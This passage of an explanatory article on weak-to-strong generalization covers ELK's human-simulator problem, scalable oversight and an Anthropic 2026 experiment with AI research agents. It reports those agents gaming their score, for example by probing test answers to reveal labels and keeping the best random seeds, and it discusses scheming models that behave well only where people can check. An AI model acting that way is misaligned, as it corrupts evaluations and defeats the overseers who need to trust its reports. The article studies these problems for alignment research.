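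## Do the conditions hold when humans supervise superhuman models?

Nearly all the supervisors described so far were small models or simple rules, and researchers had correct labels to check the students against. People supervising a superhuman model would differ from these supervisors in ways that affect most of the theorems' conditions. Burns and colleagues acknowledge two differences and say both may have made their results too optimistic.

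A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because it learns from text that people wrote. It could then fit human labels by imitating the people who gave them. The students in the 2023 experiments had no such practice at imitating their small supervisors. Larger students copied fewer mistakes in those experiments, but that trend may not continue with human supervisors, whom the student has learned to predict during pretraining.

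A superhuman student must also learn some skills in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, because nobody can demonstrate a skill that no person has. These skills may be harder to elicit than those that appear in today's pretraining data. Burns and colleagues conjecture that familiar questions help prompting more than they help fine-tuning. If so, a model's success with a few examples in its prompt is an especially poor guide to how easily people could elicit superhuman knowledge.

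### The conditions, one by one

The best-supported condition is that the student can represent the truth. A model that writes better code than any person must contain and use information about whether code works. But the theorems also require the correct answer to be a function that fine-tuning can find. If training adjusts only the last layer, it must be a simple function of the existing features. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, warn that a powerful model may represent the world very differently from how people do. For example, if a model represents a room in terms of low-level physics, working out how many people are in the room may take a very complicated function.

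The condition that the student cannot represent human errors is much less likely to hold. Common misconceptions and faulty arguments recur in text, and a model that predicts text well has to learn them. Some other mistakes are slips that are unpredictable from the question, and a short training run on few labels may not teach the student to copy the predictable ones. Still, for a large model that can adjust all its weights, it is safer to assume that the condition fails. The theorems about neighbouring inputs can still apply, because they allow a student that can copy a mistake, as long as copying it would make the student inconsistent.

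The pseudolabel correction theorem also requires people to be right more than half the time within each class. They probably are for most kinds of output that developers ask them to judge today. They can also decline to label inputs they don't understand. Those inputs then become a coverage problem, where the theorem requires accurate labels only on the inputs that people did label. But this works only if people recognize what they don't understand. If nobody suspects a certain kind of flaw in a program, people will confidently label nearly every program with that flaw as sound, so the condition is most likely to fail for the errors that matter most.

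Whether hard inputs have neighbours that people label correctly depends on why the inputs are hard. Reviewers may miss a flaw in a million lines of code but recognize the same flaw in a twenty-line program. If the student treats both programs alike, it can use correct labels on short programs to fix wrong labels on long ones. Other inputs have no easy version. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts a computer's memory through a property of transistors that people don't know about. People would misjudge a short description of this attack as readily as a long one, so the expansion the theorems need would be close to zero.

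Some human errors are due to chance, and these are the easiest to remove. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. But if all five share a misconception, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) gives sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, as an example of what a model can learn from shared errors. Agreement is attractive for a model to learn because it is a simple rule that earns approval in many cases. Many human errors follow such rules, so theorems that assume chance errors cover only part of the problem.

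The last condition is that the target lies within the supervisor's capacity. People often understand a question even when they cannot find the answer, and their labels may be enough to point the student to a distinction it already draws. But if their labels contain almost no trace of a distinction, Oliveira and Paquette's results suggest that a student cannot learn it from them, no matter when training stops.

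One way to keep the target within reach is *bootstrapping*, in which people supervise a slightly stronger model, which then supervises a stronger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and found that this clearly helped on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, the task most similar to human supervision.

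### What researchers could test now

Researchers can test all six conditions on tasks where the student is more capable than ordinary judges but experts can still establish the correct answer. These experiments are called *sandwiching* because the student's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'.

| Condition | A test with ordinary judges and experts |
|---|---|
| The student can represent the truth | Train a probe on the experts' labels, and compare its accuracy on the finished model and on an early checkpoint |
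| It cannot represent human errors | Train the student on the judges' labels, and see whether it repeats their mistakes on new questions |
| People are mostly right in each class | Have experts relabel a separate sample from each known class |
| Hard inputs have neighbours that people label correctly | Simplify the inputs that the judges got wrong without changing the correct answer, and ask the judges again |
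| Human errors are mostly chance | Have several judges label the same inputs, and count how many mistakes they share |
| The target is within people's capacity | Make the questions gradually harder, and find where the judges' labels stop tracking the experts' |

Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models to check whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. A cheaper experiment could address their worry about imitation directly by adding a large amount of the weak model's writing to the student's pretraining data and measuring how much of the gain remains.

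These tests can show that a condition fails, but they provide weaker evidence that it holds for superhuman questions, because experts must be able to answer every test question.

### Human simulators and direct translators

Christiano, Cotra and Xu, writing for the Alignment Research Center, described the worst form of imitation two years before the first weak-to-strong experiments. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a proposed plan is carried out. People watch the predicted video, and the system carries out the plan if the diamond looks safe to them.

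Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The predictor must in some sense take the tampering into account to predict the false picture correctly. To extract this information, developers add a *reporter*, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people are confident of the answer.

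Two very different reporters could result:

- The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's internal state that represents the diamond and translates it into an answer.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would conclude.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. If the camera shows a perfect fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

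Suppose that people label 10,000 cases and are fooled in 20 of them. The direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels, so its misfit is 0.2%. The human simulator reproduces even the 20 mistakes, so its misfit is zero. Training that only minimizes disagreement with the labels therefore selects the human simulator, although it is no better than its judges on any question. This is consistent with the misfit theorems, which don't guarantee any gain when the misfit is zero. If judges sometimes disagree with each other, the simulator can't predict every label, but it can still match how often they give each answer.

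A human simulator can also be consistent. If a faked video fools human judges, a slightly different version will usually fool them too, and the simulator will give the same wrong answer to both. The simulator is then robust, and pseudolabel correction fails because few of the judges' mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours.

Even with perfect labels, both reporters would fit the data equally well, so the outcome would depend on which kind of function training tends to find. Christiano and colleagues consider this a more fundamental problem than human mistakes, about which they are fairly optimistic. For example, developers could penalize an answer only when a judge is confident that another answer is better, or use an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. They estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, it can tolerate an error rate well below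 1 in 10,000. That limit is far stricter than the error rates in weak-to-strong experiments, where supervisors are often wrong on more than 1 label in 10.

### Can training favour the truth?

The truth may be simpler to learn than the judges' mistakes, which is one reason for hope. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator only has to find the right concepts in an existing model of the world. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn simple functions first, and suggest this may explain why students correct some of their supervisors' errors.

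Christiano and colleagues reply that the human simulator may instead be the simpler of the two. Its complexity depends on people, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the direct translator may become more complicated as the predictor's internal state becomes larger and less like human thought. A model trained on human text may also already contain a good simulation of people, which would make the human simulator even simpler to build. They see more promise in limiting the reporter's computation time, since a direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already computed. But this works only if the training questions are hard enough to make simulating people slow.

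*Early stopping* helps only if the student learns the truth before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. If pretraining has already taught the student to predict human judgments, it may learn human mistakes as quickly as the truth. Christiano and colleagues treat early stopping as one way to favour simple functions, so the same counterexample applies to it.

In the 2023 experiments, the *confidence loss*, which pushes the student towards its own current answers, reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly where the supervisor was wrong. In a few cases the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels it was trained on. A direct translator should behave this way. But if a student already leans towards predicting its judges, the same loss would make it a more confident human simulator.

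Harris and colleagues try to use the student's ability to model its judges. During training, each prompt describes the judge's faults. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better judge than any in training. In one experiment, a small language model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. With accurate descriptions, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. However, three of the nine training runs failed to make the model accept fewer wrong answers. The method also requires developers to describe the judges' faults, so it offers little protection against faults they don't know about.

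The most direct way to change the conditions is to help people judge, so that their labels improve. Methods for doing this are called *scalable oversight*. For example, one model might criticize another's output, or two models might debate in front of a human judge. Even a small improvement can have a large effect. In the earlier example of hidden flaws in programs, a supervisor who missed three of every five flawed programs produced a student that missed them all. If an AI critic helps people find one more of every five, most labels for flawed programs become correct, and the best-fitting student that treats flawed programs alike will catch them all.

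Christiano and colleagues expect even this to have a limit. Assisted judges learn by proposing and testing ideas that people can understand, while a neural network learns whatever improves its predictions. If the network's way of learning is much more efficient, the judges may need far more computation to keep up than it took to train the network.

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for other ways to favour the direct translator and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the total. One family relies on the human simulator's answers sometimes changing abruptly. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a false picture, and does it faster on each attempt until the movement falls between two camera frames. The human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well,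 while the direct translator's answer hardly changes. Developers could therefore penalize reporters that change their answer when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" would then reverse the meaning with only a tiny internal change, and the direct translator would be penalized for changing its answer.

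These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. The Center rejects a method if it can describe any plausible case in which the method fails, however unlikely, because it wants methods that still work for much more capable models. The counterexamples show that nobody has a guarantee against human simulators, but they leave open whether ordinary training usually produces them. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

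### Anthropic's 2026 experiment

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic got the best results so far by having AI agents search for better training methods. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. The student's task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. It had four billion parameters, and its supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 served as the agents, working in parallel for a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each was given a different, loosely described starting point, and they shared findings and code.

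Several of the agents' methods use the mechanisms that the theory describes:

- One method, with a PGR of 0.93, first looks for a pattern in the student's activations that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. The weak labels then determine which end of the pattern means "better". This is close to pure elicitation.
- Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is from the supervisor's confidence and the student's own opinion, and corrects the labels accordingly.
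- A third, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the structure of the student's representation, partly by checking whether similar examples have the same label.

The methods were less successful on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code result was about double what the researchers' methods achieved. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

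One of the methods brought no clear improvement when it was tried on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the research post identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial is therefore not direct evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's own preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct the labels when they asked it for a one-word choice. They did not try letting the model reason first.

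The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each question, which was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring result. Some changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

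This is good evidence that much better training methods exist for a small model supervising a larger one, but weaker evidence about human supervision. The supervisor's errors were those of a tiny language model, and the agents improved their methods against a score that depends on correct labels. People also caught the agents' tricks by reading and understanding what the agents had done, which becomes harder as the work becomes more complicated.

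### Rare errors

Even if every condition held, the theorems would limit only average error. Suppose 1 in 100,000 programs contains a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker), and a student misses every backdoor but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is 0.001%. A guarantee of at most 0.1% error would be far better than any bound in the experiments described here, but still 100 times too weak to rule out this student. Testing on random programs has the same difficulty, because a developer would need about 300,000 correctly labeled programs, and a student that made no mistakes on them, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.001%.

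Using the student to choose among actions can turn rare errors into common ones. For example, a planning system for the vault might generate a million plans, 1,000 of which tamper with the camera. The student might recognize 990 of these but score the other 10 higher than any plan that leaves the camera alone, because a faked picture can look perfect. The student would be wrong about only 10 plans in a million, but a system that carries out the highest-scoring plan would choose one of those 10 every time.

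The theorems' guarantees do not apply here, because they assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, while the planner selects the inputs where the student's score is most inflated. Reinforcement learning against a reward model similarly favors outputs with inflated scores. Burns and colleagues list this as an open problem because they measured only the accuracy of their reward models, without using them for training. They also argue that strong benchmark results alone cannot ensure the reliability that high-stakes uses require.

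### Students with aims of their own

The theorems treat the student as a function that training selects because it fits the labels. A sufficiently capable model might instead give the answers its developers want during training to serve some other goal, then act differently once nobody can check. Researchers call this *scheming* or deceptive alignment. Such a student can fit the weak labels well, and even correct its supervisor's mistakes, but this is not evidence of how it will behave later.

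Coverage expansion extends good behaviour from labelled inputs to unlabelled ones only if the student treats neighbouring inputs alike, even when people can check one and not the other. A scheming student that can tell the two apart has a strong incentive to treat them differently.

In the forum post *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh proposes different tests depending on whether the model might be scheming. If it is not, sandwiching experiments are enough. If it might be, one team should build models that try to undermine a training method, and another team should show that the method still works on them. Ansh concedes that this second test may be too strict for methods that examine a model's activations, because the attacking team could shape those activations in ways a real schemer could not. Ansh does not see how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong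 methods work on scheming models, but does not consider this a fatal problem.

### The "leap of faith"

The sharpest disagreement is about whether anyone should rely on weak-to-strong generalization for tasks that people cannot check. Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, calls this a "leap of faith on generalization" and does not favour it, although he co-authored the 2023 experiments. A superhuman model would probably understand when developers were taking this leap, which makes it a natural moment for the model to turn against them, even though they might have plenty of evidence from other tasks and could occasionally pay for a very expensive check.

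Leike still sees uses for the method that don't require the leap. Developers could train a model with scalable oversight and compare its answers with those of a copy trained by weak-to-strong methods on human labels. This would be one of several consistency checks, along with asking the same question in different ways and examining the model's internal workings. Each check makes it harder for a model to lie without being caught. A model could pass them all only by being honest or by lying with extraordinary consistency, and Leike hopes that enough checks would make such lying too hard for even the best models.

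Ansh goes further and argues that researchers should treat weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight as a single field. Scalable oversight improves the labels and weak-to-strong generalization improves what the student learns from them, so in Ansh's view developers should combine the two freely and compare them on the same tasks. Others object to calling weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique, because the name describes something that happens in training but doesn't specify who provides the labels, how the student learns from them or why the result would be safe.

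Even an able student may need weak labels to identify the behaviour that people want, as the pirate experiment of Somerstep and colleagues suggests. This is a possible reply to a related objection, that weak labels seem unnecessary if the student is honest because developers could ask it for the answers. A model may be able to predict both which programs are safe and which would pass a human review, and the labels have to indicate which of the two it should report. If reviewers make systematic mistakes, more labels may make the model more likely to predict what passes review instead of what is safe.

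Ansh suggests that developers train a model on hard problems that people happen to be good at checking, and hope that it does well on equally hard problems in a neighbouring field. The usual plan is to train it on easy problems and hope that it does well on hard ones, which requires it to generalize further. Designing secure cryptography, for example, may be as difficult as research on AI safety, but people have worked on it for much longer. Developers could also test the exact model they plan to use on such problems, rather than extrapolate from smaller models. However, a scheming model could probably tell which field it was working in, and behave well only where people can check.
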